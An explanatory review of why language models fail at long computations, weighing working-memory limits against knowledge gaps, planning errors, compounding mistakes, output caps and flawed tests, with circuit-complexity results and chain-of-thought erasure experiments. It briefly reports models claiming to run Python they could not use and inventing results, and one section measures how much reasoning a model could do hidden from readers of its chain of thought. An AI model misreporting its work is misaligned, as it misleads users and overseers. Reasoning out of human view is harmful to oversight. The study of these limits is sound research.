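# Working-memory limits or missing knowledge: diagnosing why language models fail at long step-by-step computations

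## What the two explanations say, and the rival explanations

Large language models often solve a small instance of a problem but fail on a larger one that requires the same procedure. One clear example is calculating a determinant, a single number derived from a square grid of numbers. The textbook method works at any size. It breaks the grid into smaller grids, calculates their determinants and combines the results in a fixed pattern. *LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J., 2026) tested ten models on 50 determinants at each of three sizes, with tools switched off and an instruction to show every step. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, got all 50 right at 3×3, 39 at 4×4 and 6 at 5×5. OpenAI's older GPT-4o got 49, 11 and 0. OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model from Google made no mistakes at any size.

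One explanation for the failures is a knowledge gap, meaning the model lacks a fact, rule or procedure that the task needs. The other is a limit on how much intermediate state the model can hold and use at once, whatever it knows. Agarwal and colleagues favour this capacity limit, writing that their results suggest "a working memory limit rather than a knowledge gap". The distinction matters in practice because better training data or a fuller prompt can close a knowledge gap, while a capacity limit calls for notes, tools or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

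### How a transformer produces text, and where it could keep things

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a kind of neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a short run of digits. The network sends the tokens through a fixed number of layers, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. One run through the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. The software appends that token to the text and starts another pass, in a loop called autoregressive generation. Each new token depends on everything before it, so a wrong digit on line 3 of a calculation becomes part of the input for line 4. The context window is the largest number of tokens, prompt and output together, that the network can take in.

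A forward pass uses the same number of layers however hard the question is, so a model that must answer immediately has to fit the whole calculation into those layers. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) reviews theoretical work showing that a single pass cannot solve many problems in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. Chain of thought eases this limit by having the model write out intermediate results before its answer. Each token it writes adds another forward pass, and later passes can read the earlier results. Developers train reasoning models such as o1 to write long chains of thought, usually with reinforcement learning (training by reward). Millière and Rathkopf point out that a model can solve a problem it previously failed when it is allowed to write a longer chain.

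The weights, the activations and the text in the context could each act as memory for a language model. The weights are numbers that are set by training and stay fixed while the model answers. They store facts and procedures, so they resemble long-term memory. The activations are the numbers that the layers compute during a forward pass, and any intermediate result that the model has not written down exists only in them. Later passes can use the activations of earlier tokens, but those depend only on the text up to that point, so the network has no separate register to overwrite. The text in the context is the only one of the three that a person can read.

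*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) compares a transformer to a person who multiplies long numbers reliably with pencil and paper but fails without them. The person knows the same rules in both cases. A transformer likewise applies fixed weights repeatedly to an external context, which serves as the paper.

### Where the term "working memory" comes from

George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram coined the term "working memory" in 1960. It took on its present meaning in psychology through experiments by Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch in the early 1970s. The leading theory at the time held that one short-term store both kept new information for a few seconds and served as the workspace for reasoning. Some patients did not fit the theory because they could repeat back only about two digits, yet their general thinking was normal. Baddeley (2021), in *Developing the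 Concept of Working Memory*, recalls that he and Hitch had no such patients available, so they imitated the condition by having students repeat sequences of up to eight digits while solving reasoning problems. Under that theory, eight digits should have filled the store and stopped the reasoning, but the students took about 50% longer and their error rate stayed near 5%.

Baddeley and Hitch concluded that the workspace consists of an attentional controller (the "central executive") and separate temporary stores for verbal and visual material. They chose the name "working memory" to emphasize what the system does more than how much it stores. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives mental arithmetic as the classic example and puts the typical span for a new series of items at three or four. Researchers agree on little beyond this. Nelson Cowan surveyed nine definitions in use, according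 to the Psychonomic Society's *#whatWM?*, and some theorists doubt that working memory is a distinct system at all.

The term "working memory" was already ambiguous, and researchers on language models have given it further meanings. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) treats the model as the central executive and the context window as its buffer. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), Anthropic describes the context window itself as the model's working memory. In *United Minds or Isolated Agents?*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead define working memory as a limited budget of attention, much smaller than the window. They call the comparison with people a design analogy that makes no claim about the mechanism.

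Some of the resemblance is measurable. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes an experiment that gave an early version of ChatGPT the n-back task, a standard test in which the test-taker says whether each item in a stream matches the item n places earlier. The model's limit looked very similar to the human one, and rewording the instructions did not remove it. The students' digits suggest a difference, though. A person under load can slow down, but a forward pass can't take extra time, so a model under load either writes more tokens or makes more mistakes.

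### Why a large window is not a large working memory

The context window determines how much text a model can receive. The number of separate items a model can keep apart and use is a different quantity, which Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) measured in small open models in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*. They gave each model a list of pairs, each an entity and its assigned task, and then asked for one entity's task. They recorded the shortest list at which recall fell more than halfway from the model's score on a single pair to chance. In the Pythia family, that length was between 3 and 6 pairs for every size from 410 million to 12 billion weights. A list that short takes up a small fraction of any of those models' windows.

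Interference has a similar effect. When the same keys repeatedly receive new values, old values interfere with recall of the current ones, and *Unable to Forget* (2025) concludes that a longer window does not by itself fix this. *Instruction Capacity* found that, with input length held constant, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost 100% with 2 keys to track and below 5% with 46. Across models, model size predicted performance, but window length did not. Long windows do work when a question needs one clearly identified fact. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found that Claude could retrieve such facts from any position in texts that filled up to 97.5% of its window.

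A model can have the right value available and still fail to use it. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, two labelled values separated by filler text and asked for the earlier one. With 1,024 tokens of filler after each value, it was wrong 400 times out of 400. When they restated the correct value near the question, it was right 399 times. In trials with 256 tokens of filler where the model answered wrongly, a simple classifier trained on its activations recovered the correct value 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance.

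Two values are a light load, so this is a failure of access, not storage. Scores alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of failure. Ravulapalli and Chadha show why with a simple model in which above-chance recall is proportional to the probability that the language model retained the value times the probability that it then found it. Perfect storage with access half the time gives the same curve as storage half the time with perfect access.

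### Telling a knowledge gap from a capacity limit

In principle, an experimenter can distinguish the two explanations by changing one thing at a time. Writing the missing rule into the prompt should help only if the model lacks that knowledge. Reducing the load, meaning the number of intermediate values that must be available at once, should help only if the model has reached a capacity limit.

Failure on larger matrices is weaker evidence of a working-memory limit than it seems. The determinant of a 3×3 matrix can be found with a shortcut, the rule of Sarrus, which multiplies along diagonals and gives wrong answers for larger matrices. A model that had learned only this shortcut would score 50 out of 50 at 3×3 and fail at 5×5 because it did not know the general method. Agarwal and colleagues partly address this concern by observing that models correctly describe the general algorithm at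 5×5 before failing to carry it out.

### The rivals

Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system can do under ideal conditions, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply this distinction to language models in only one direction. Researchers readily doubt that a good score proves competence but rarely doubt that a bad score disproves it. If a competent model can still score badly, at least six other explanations for a failure on long problems are possible.

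The model may plan badly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). A model can know every operation and still choose a wrong order, or a method whose work grows very quickly with the size of the problem. For example, the textbook expansion of a 5×5 determinant requires 60 2×2 determinants, while Gaussian elimination takes 10 elimination steps.

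The model may also make mistakes at a small, constant rate. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, even if nothing about its memory changes along the way.

A model's earlier errors may cause later ones. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes they planted, the worse the models did on later turns, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were no less prone to it, but recent reasoning models largely avoided it.

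A long calculation can also fail because it reaches the output limit, the maximum number of tokens that a model provider or experimenter allows in a response. In the determinant tests, the limit was 8,192 tokens for most models and 16,384 for three. Any such test needs to count truncated responses separately, as Agarwal and colleagues did.

A model may stop early even when it has working memory left. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) compared procedures of 5 steps with procedures of 95. In the two most affected models, the share of responses that carried out exactly the prescribed number of steps fell by 57 and 54 percentage points. In the second of these, nearly all of the loss came from responses that did too few steps. Another model lost under 3 points. In the linear algebra tests, abandoned or invented calculations rose from 17% of failures on 3×3 matrices to 47% on 5×5 matrices.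 On a harder task that builds on the determinant, some models said they were running Python, which they could not do, and made up the result. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as a symptom of overload, but a model whose training had rewarded short answers might do the same with capacity left over.

Finally, a low score may reflect a flaw in the test. GPT-5.2 solved 14 of 30 determinants of 5×5 matrices written in LaTeX, a typesetting notation, and 26 or 27 when the same matrices were written as plain tables or lists. Comparisons between people and models can also mislead when the conditions differ. Millière and Rathkopf recount a study in which people beat language models at tracking grammatical agreement across nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people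 or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that prompt format, the way text splits into tokens and restrictions on the output can all lower a score.

| Explanation | The problem grows | The prompt supplies the algorithm | The model may use notes or tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | Failure wherever the missing rule applies; small cases may survive on a shortcut | Large gain | Notes help little; a tool helps if it contains the rule |
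| Capacity limit | Accuracy falls as the load rises, even if the number of steps stays the same | Little change | Large gain if notes or tools reduce what the model must hold at once |
| Planning failure | More wrong choices of step or method, with the chosen steps done correctly | Large gain if the text also fixes the order of steps | Some gain; the model must still ask the tool for the right thing |
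| Small error rate at every step | Smooth decline with the number of steps; step accuracy stays flat | Little change | Tools help a lot; notes help mainly if the model uses them to check its work |
| Errors that breed errors | Step accuracy falls once the first mistakes appear | Little change | Gain if corrected notes replace the faulty record |
| Output limit | Sudden failure at the size where the working overruns the cap; unfinished responses | Little change | Tools help by shortening the output; longer notes can make things worse |
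| Decision to stop early | Missing steps, with room left in the output | Little change unless the prompt also insists on every step | A tool helps if the model calls it; notes alone need not |
| Flawed test | Depends on the flaw; scores move with format or scoring | No consistent change | No consistent change |

Giving the model the algorithm separates the explanations about knowledge and planning from the others, but does little to tell the others apart. Giving it tools distinguishes the explanations poorly, because a program that calculates the determinant removes the working-memory load, the arithmetic slips and most of the output at once. Notes can mislead too, since the restated value that fixed Qwen2.5-3B's failure was a note, but that failure had little to do with load.

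### Why ruling out missing knowledge is not enough

If a model knows the procedure, we can infer that it ran out of working memory only if no other explanation exists. Sinha and colleagues show how this assumption fails. They gave models the knowledge they needed, in a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. They also gave them the plan, by telling them in each turn which word's number to add to the total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but when they had to answer without written steps, even the best model's chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Neither missing knowledge nor bad planning could be the reason. Part of the later decline came from the models' own earlier mistakes, not from a limit on what they can hold in working memory.

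The other evidence for a memory limit in determinants has the same weakness. Agarwal and colleagues report that certain errors, such as misremembering a value the model had stated correctly much earlier, never occurred at 3×3 but appeared at 4×4 and 5×5. A capacity limit would produce that pattern, but a constant, low rate of miscopying could too, since a short calculation offers few chances to miscopy.

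A case for a capacity limit therefore needs evidence that failures increase with the load when the number of steps stays the same, and decrease when the load falls. The decline in performance can be gradual. In the models that Ravulapalli and Chadha tested, a gradual decline in recall fitted the data as the list grew. A capacity limit and compounding errors can also occur together, because a heavier load may raise the error rate at each step. The same falling curve would then reflect both.

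## What a transformer can compute in one pass and by writing out steps

The fixed number of layers in a forward pass limits what a language model can compute in one pass, whatever it knows. Theorists have proved a good deal about which problems this limit rules out and how writing out steps removes it. Their results help with diagnosis because they distinguish failures when a model must answer at once from failures when it writes out every step. The results are easy to overstate because most describe what happens as a problem grows without bound, while any real test uses problems of a particular size.

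### Why one pass has a fixed depth

At every token position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers that each layer updates using the previous layer's output at that position and earlier ones. If one step of a calculation needs the result of another, it has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can do in one pass. A longer prompt gives each layer more positions to process in parallel, but it doesn't raise this limit.

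Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. It can be much smaller than the total number of operations. Adding eight numbers always takes seven additions, but adding them one at a time has a serial depth of 7, while adding them in pairs (four sums, then two, then one) has a serial depth of 3. A transformer can do a great deal of work in one pass if the work can be split up like this.

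### Shallow circuits

Theorists make this idea exact by comparing the network with a circuit, a diagram of simple operations called gates in which the outputs of some gates feed others. A circuit's size is how many gates it has in total, while its depth counts only the gates that a signal passes through on the longest route across it. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n.

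William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one forward pass of a transformer on an input of length n lies in the class TC0, provided that the number of layers is fixed and the network stores each number with about log n bits. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth, and of size at most a fixed power of n, can solve using NOT gates and AND, OR and majority gates with any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count in a single layer. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds on Merrill and Sabharwal's result and calls circuits of this kind shallow. About log n bits let the network represent an average over n positions precisely enough to count. If the number of bits is constant, the network can't do this, and a pass falls into AC0, a smaller class without majority gates.

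Shallow circuits can multiply, divide, sort and add up n numbers, since these problems are all in TC0. They can also add a long list of numbers modulo 60, as when adding up minutes on a clock. The order of the list doesn't matter, so the sum depends only on how often each value occurs, and a circuit can count all the values at the same time.

The problem changes if the numbers are replaced with shuffles of five objects and the task is to find the overall effect of performing them in order. The 60 shuffles that an even number of swaps can produce form a group called A5. Counting no longer helps, because the same shuffles in a different order usually give a different result. The obvious method keeps a running product and updates it once per shuffle. A faster method repeatedly combines neighbouring pairs, which takes 7 rounds for 128 shuffles and 8 rounds for 256. The number of rounds grows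 slowly but without limit, so this method eventually needs more depth than any fixed number of layers provides.

Most complexity theorists believe no cleverer shallow method exists, though nobody has proved it. David Barrington showed in 1989 that the A5 problem is as hard as anything in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates solve in depth proportional to log n. A shallow family for A5 therefore exists only if TC0 and NC1 are the same class. Anthropic's computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, published in November 2026, separates two classes of arithmetic problems but does not settle this question. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

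A problem can be sensitive to order without being serial. Another 60-element group, A4 × Z5, is also sensitive to order, but it has a shallow circuit because it breaks down into simpler parts in which order does not matter. Adding two numbers of any length can also be done with a shallow circuit. It is in AC0, the weaker of the two constant-depth classes, as He and colleagues note in their table of examples. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a survey by Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), wrongly lists multi-digit addition among the things a constant-depth transformer cannot compute without written steps. A model's errors on long additions when it answers at once may have several causes, but circuit depth is not a proven one.

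### How written steps add depth

Each pass can read the tokens written in earlier passes, so a model working on the A5 problem can keep track of the running product by writing it after every shuffle. To produce each new token, the network finds the previous product and the next shuffle in its context and looks up their combination, which takes a small, fixed amount of work. After n tokens it has carried out n steps in sequence, however few layers it has.

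The same method works for circuits in general. Yuan and colleagues report that Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that a transformer of constant depth and constant precision can simulate any circuit of size T with T written steps. Each written step records the output of one gate, and later passes look up the outputs they need. A wide, shallow circuit therefore takes as many written steps as a narrow, deep one with the same number of gates.

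Shorter chains of written steps add less computing power. Yuan and colleagues also summarize work by Merrill and Sabharwal, who found that a chain whose length grows with log n, where n is the input length, adds modest power, while a chain proportional to n is enough for every regular language. A regular language is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in one left-to-right reading. Tracking an A5 product is such a task, with one state for each of the 60 possible products.

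Written tokens add depth to the computation only if their content comes from earlier passes. Some researchers have tried giving models filler tokens, such as a row of dots, before the answer. The filler is the same whatever the model computed, so it gives the final pass more positions to work with but no more depth.

These are all existence results, meaning that some setting of the weights can perform the computation, but training may not find it.

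### The ceiling of a task

He and colleagues start from the other end. They take a transformer that someone has already trained, by whatever method, and ask how well it can do without the content of its chain of thought. Their answer depends on a property of the task that they call its ceiling. Fix a depth d and a size exponent s. The ceiling for inputs of length n is then

ceiling(n) = the highest probability, over all circuits C of depth at most d and size at most n^s, that C(x) is the correct answer for a randomly drawn input x.

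A model that makes a constant number of forward passes is a shallow circuit, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling for shallow circuits. The guessing rate for an A5 product is 1/60, and if TC0 and NC1 differ, the ceiling for long random sequences is also 1/60, up to a vanishing error. For a sum modulo 60, the ceiling is 1. Some tasks fall in between, such as tracking shuffles drawn from all 120 arrangements of five objects. A shallow circuit can count how many of the shuffles are odd (take an odd number of swaps), which halves the possible answers, so the ceiling is 1/60, compared with 1/120 for blind guessing.

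Two tests of the same procedure can differ in whether a model needs written steps, depending on their inputs. Suppose a test uses A5 sequences in which at most three shuffles move any objects. A shallow circuit can pick out those shuffles and combine them, so the ceiling on one-pass accuracy is close to 1.

He and colleagues prove three theorems about chains of thought. Under the necessity theorem, replacing a model's chain with text that doesn't depend on the chain's contents lowers the model's accuracy to or below the ceiling for a single pass. This follows because the passes that wrote the original chain no longer contribute to the answer, which leaves one pass over the question and some irrelevant text.

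The depth theorem limits how closely a shallow procedure can imitate the model's chains. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the distance between the procedure's chains and the model's must be at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. For a model that gets 90% of long A5 products right, the distance is at least 0.88, so a shallow procedure cannot even approximately imitate its chains. Therefore, no training method can compress the reasoning for such a task into a fixed number of tokens and keep the accuracy.

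The locality theorem concerns the model's final pass, which produces the answer after the chain ends. That pass must be able to compute the answer from the question and the finished chain, so any long sequential work has to happen while the model is writing the chain.

### Erasing the chain

To test the theorems, He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to compute products in several groups. Models that learned to write out the running product scored 100% on A5 at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. They then continued training partly trained models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. Those models reached 71% to 80% with their chains and fell to the guessing rate without them.

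The experimenters trained other models to answer without a chain of thought, giving them the correct running product at every position so that lack of guidance could not explain a failure. Deeper models tracked the product further. Two layers were enough for about 8 elements, four layers for about 30, and eight layers for about 110. These figures did not change with longer inputs, as expected for models of fixed depth.

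Two further results have more to do with training than with depth. On A4 × Z5, which a shallow circuit could solve perfectly, the models without a chain scored only 25% at length 128. They had learned to compute the part of the answer that counting can give and guessed the rest. In the second result, four-layer models learned to write only some of the running products, such as every second one, and stayed at the guessing rate at every length. He and colleagues present this as evidence that the chain has to grow with the input, but a chain with every second product does grow with the input. Similar four-layer models could also track about 30 elements in one pass without a chain. Combining two more elements per written step was well within their depth, so the training must have failed to find the solution.

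Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, were also tested on the same A5 problem, written as a story about an object that turns from one named orientation to another. The prompt included the result of every rotation it used, so the models did not need to know any group theory. With its chain of thought, the largest model got 62% of problems right for 4 rotations and 29% for 8. When the chain was replaced by filler or left out, no model got more than 3% right at any length.

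The ceiling does not explain that collapse, because the Qwen3 models did equally badly without a chain on the two control groups, where a shallow circuit can get every answer right. They also failed on 4 rotations, although a two-layer network trained for the task could handle about 8. The experiment measured how much these models had learned to compute with an unfamiliar table without writing out steps. With a chain, the largest model scored 7.5% at 12 rotations, but some of that decline may come from the 2,048-token limit on its output.

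Nobody knows how well a transformer could do on ordinary mathematics problems in a single pass. He et al. tested four open reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and found that accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points when the chain of thought was replaced with filler. For Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, it fell by 82 points. Without their chains, the models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500, and the largest model solved the most. Those percentages are lower bounds on what a single pass could achieve, because a model trained to answer at once might do better. The drop therefore shows how much these models relied on their chains, but not how much of the benchmark requires one.

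Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling its individual tokens was as bad as deleting the chain, even though the correct answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains. When the chain was cut to its first half, Qwen3-32B got 33% of the 2024 AIME problems right, and the answer already appeared in that half for 38% of them. A proof by He and colleagues shows that two models can write identical chains and respond in opposite ways when the chains are shuffled, so a drop in accuracy after such edits may only reflect how the model reads unfamiliar text. Erasing the chain avoids that problem.

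### Opaque serial depth

Layers are a rough unit of sequential computation, since each layer contains many operations in sequence. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) offers a finer measure, intended to show how much reasoning a model could do hidden from a person reading its chain of thought. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can perform between two points that a person can read. For an ordinary transformer those points are the tokens, so the measure covers one forward pass.

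The calculation breaks the network down into elementary operations that take one or two numbers. A sum of n numbers then has depth log2 n, because the circuit adds in pairs. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of 9, with the layers contributing 2, 4 and 3. At the maximum text length, the same method gives a depth of 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion weights, and 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the largest model's depth. In the TC0 analysis, this small increase disappears because a majority gate reads all its inputs in one step.

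These numbers are upper bounds. The definition uses the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network, but finding that circuit is generally infeasible. The method instead counts the depth of the network as built, which may be much greater. A depth of 11,662 therefore doesn't mean that the model can carry out thousands of useful steps before it writes a token. The real number is probably far lower, since the small transformers in the A5 experiments managed about 110 elements with eight layers.

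The measure is more useful for comparing designs. In a recurrent network, which passes hidden numbers from one token to the next, opaque depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. In a model that reasons by feeding its hidden numbers back into itself instead of writing tokens, it grows in proportion to the length of that hidden chain. If a model has a lasting memory that people can't read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no bound in terms of the network's size and the text length. For such systems, readers can infer little about the depth of the computation from the absence of written steps. The method also depends on a judgement about what a person can read, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge has no formal definition.

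### Answers with and without written steps

On ordinary benchmarks, writing out steps helps a lot on some tasks and not on others. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, gave three models from 2024 the same questions with and without room for written steps. The models either had to answer directly, with a cap of 32 tokens for most tasks, or could write up to 2,048 tokens of working. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems, MMLU and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, and HumanEval asks for short computer programs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with written steps.

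| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Writing out steps added 54 to 68 points on the mathematics problems and 0 to 5 points on the multiple-choice tests. Kurtulush takes this as a sign that mathematics needs more serial depth than a single pass provides. Kurtulush registered the prediction in advance, though some results for the smallest model were already available.

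The size of the gain is convincing, but the explanation is weaker because it depends on labels that sort the benchmarks by depth. A second language model, asked to classify individual questions by the kind of computation they need, agreed poorly with the labels (kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and the target was 0.7). Kurtulush argues that the broader depth classes hold despite such disagreements. The benchmarks also differ in ways other than depth. Guessing scores 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, and a model may have seen the ARC questions during training, in which case the high scores without written steps are weak evidence about depth.

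Capping the output also only roughly approximates a single pass. A model that writes 32 tokens makes 32 passes, and it could use a few of them for intermediate results. The results were least orderly on HumanEval, where the cap was 256 tokens. Writing out steps lowered the smallest Qwen model's score by 29 points and raised the largest's by 23, although the task and its supposed depth were the same for both.

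### How far the theorems reach

A problem of one fixed size always has a shallow circuit, because at worst the circuit can be a table that lists the correct answer to every possible input. Such a table is enormous, but its size is a fixed number, and the theory only rules out sizes that grow too quickly with n. He and colleagues therefore have to fix the depth and the size exponent before they define the ceiling. Otherwise the ceiling would be 1 at every length, for every task.

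Depth alone doesn't rule out computing a 5×5 determinant in one pass, even without a giant table. The determinant is a sum of 120 products of five entries, each with a plus or minus sign. Multiplying five numbers in pairs takes three rounds, and adding 120 terms in pairs takes seven. Ten rounds of arithmetic are therefore enough, and the smallest model in Kurtulush's experiment has 28 layers. But the model would have to have learned this method, and it would need to compute 120 products at the same time, which is a heavy load. The depth of the best known circuits grows slowly with matrix size. Computational Complexity explains that the determinant of an n×n matrix has arithmetic circuits of polynomial size whose depth is of order (log n)².

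One bound on multi-layer transformers needs no unproved assumption, and it illustrates how remote the guarantee can be. Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024 that a transformer with L layers cannot reliably apply L functions in sequence, each to the result of the one before, when

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

Here H is the number of attention heads in each layer (the units that fetch information from other positions), d is the number of values each head handles, p is the number of bits per value, and n is the length of the prompt. Kurtulush solved this for n. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 heads of 128 values at 16 bits, so the left side is 57,344. With 28 layers, the bound applies only to prompts longer than about 10^(10^34) tokens, and each extra layer raises this threshold by multiplying the exponent by 16. The benchmark questions were a few hundred to a few thousand tokens long. Kurtulush therefore uses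 the theorem to motivate the experiment and does not claim that it predicts the results.

The A5 theorems show that, under an unproven assumption, a network must fail on long enough inputs. They give no comparable estimate of the length at which a given network fails, so that has to be found by experiment. A similar result for networks with constant precision needs no unproven assumption. These networks cannot do better than guessing on parity (whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of 1s), because theorists have proved that AC0 circuits can't. Parity is easy for networks with log n bits of precision, where n is the length of the string.

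The one-pass limit doesn't apply to a whole calculation when the model writes out its steps. Most failures that prompt a "working memory" diagnosis happen under this condition. In the determinant tests, for example, models failed at 5×5 despite instructions to show every step. The fixed depth of a forward pass can't explain this, except in two circumstances that the transcript should reveal.

The model may have written its steps too coarsely. If it writes down the value of a 3×3 determinant with no working, it has to compute six products and their sum within a few tokens. It may also have run out of tokens. On a serial task the chain of steps has to grow with the problem, and He and colleagues conjecture that for a product of n elements of A5 its length must grow at least as fast as n divided by log n. Capping the output therefore limits the depth of the computation again. If the steps are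 small and the response is complete, the failure comes from what the model knows, how it chose its steps or how accurately it carried them out.

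## Checking that the model knows the procedure

Attributing a failure to limited working memory assumes that the model knows the procedure. Experimenters can check this in five ways, each giving stronger evidence than the one before. They can ask the model to describe the procedure, perform a single step, solve small problems, solve small problems that it can't have memorised, or carry out a procedure written into the prompt. All five tasks are short, so a limit on holding intermediate results should have little effect.

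### Describing the procedure

Agarwal and colleagues noted that models described the determinant algorithm correctly before failing on 5×5 matrices. This is the weakest check of whether a model knows the procedure. A correct description proves only that the model can reproduce an explanation, which it may have learned as text from the many textbooks that cover determinants. A garbled description doesn't prove ignorance either, because a model may perform a calculation that it explains badly.

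Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both chose 9.11 as the larger number when asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. Claude Sonnet 4 also calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21. When asked how to compare decimals, both models described the correct method, and Claude Sonnet 4 correctly compared the same two numbers as an illustration. Comparing two short numbers puts almost no load on working memory, so a memory limit can't explain the error.

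Zhang concludes that explaining a procedure and executing it are separate abilities, which the training of transformers does not connect. The argument has three parts:

- Strings such as "9.11" occur in dates and software versions as well as in arithmetic, so training gives them an averaged representation that doesn't behave like a number. The older open model LLaMA2-7B completed "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", and "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal".
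- The feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, store patterns of results instead of carrying out arithmetic.
- Training rewards only the prediction of the next token, so nothing ties a description of multiplication to the act of multiplying. Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems as explanations, as equations and as sentences containing the result. LLaMA2-7B's representations of the explanations lay far from its representations of the other two forms.

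The decimal examples show that a model's good description of a procedure is poor evidence that it can carry the procedure out. The rest of the argument is weaker. Explanations and equations differ in vocabulary, length and layout, so their representations would probably be separate even in a model that executed every procedure perfectly. A model that writes out its steps can also read its own description in later passes, which connects the description to the execution. Zhang limits the analysis to models without tools or explicit reasoning steps. The argument also wrongly places multiplication outside TC0.

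Zhang expects the fault to persist across model families and sizes unless the architecture changes, but the decimal error depends more on training than that suggests. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) reports that further training to follow instructions cut Gemma-2B's error rate from 80% to 5% but raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 95% to 100%. Larger models were not consistently better. The exact figures are doubtful, since ten runs of one prompt can't produce 95%, but the architecture can't be the whole cause of an error that extra training nearly removes in Gemma-2B.

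The software company Opper asked four newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, to compare 9.9 and 9.11, and all four answered correctly. One question per model is thin evidence, and the example is now famous enough to appear in training data. The question is also ambiguous, because version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9. When 16x Eval, a vendor of model-testing software, asked which version was bigger, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9 and explained its answer by treating the numbers as decimals. Some of the original errors may have come from misinterpreting the question. The 2026 survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* still lists the error as systematic and attributes it to the way text is split into tokens, which can leave a model comparing 11 with 9.

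Long addition is a better test because experimenters can always generate new problems. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) gave frontier models from 2024 and 2025 pairs of random numbers with 1 to 100 digits, 100 pairs at each length, and asked for only the answer. Every model without a code tool fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers grew, and most already made errors at 20 digits. Carrying errors and misaligned digits accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. There are about 10^40 pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a model that adds such a pair correctly must be using something more general than a stored answer. These models still have a gap between explaining and executing, but it looks more like unreliable execution than a missing procedure.

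### One step on its own

Performing a single step correctly, such as calculating one 2×2 determinant, shows that a model can do that step, but not that it can combine the steps. When calculating a 3×3 determinant, for example, a model may get every 2×2 determinant right but not know to alternate their signs when adding them.

A step test can mislead if its numbers are too easy. In a matrix with entries between −9 and 9, a 2×2 determinant is never larger than 162, but a 4×4 determinant can reach 104,976. The last stage of a 5×5 calculation multiplies numbers up to that size by single digits and adds the results. The experimenter should therefore take the test steps from the long calculations that failed and keep the same values.

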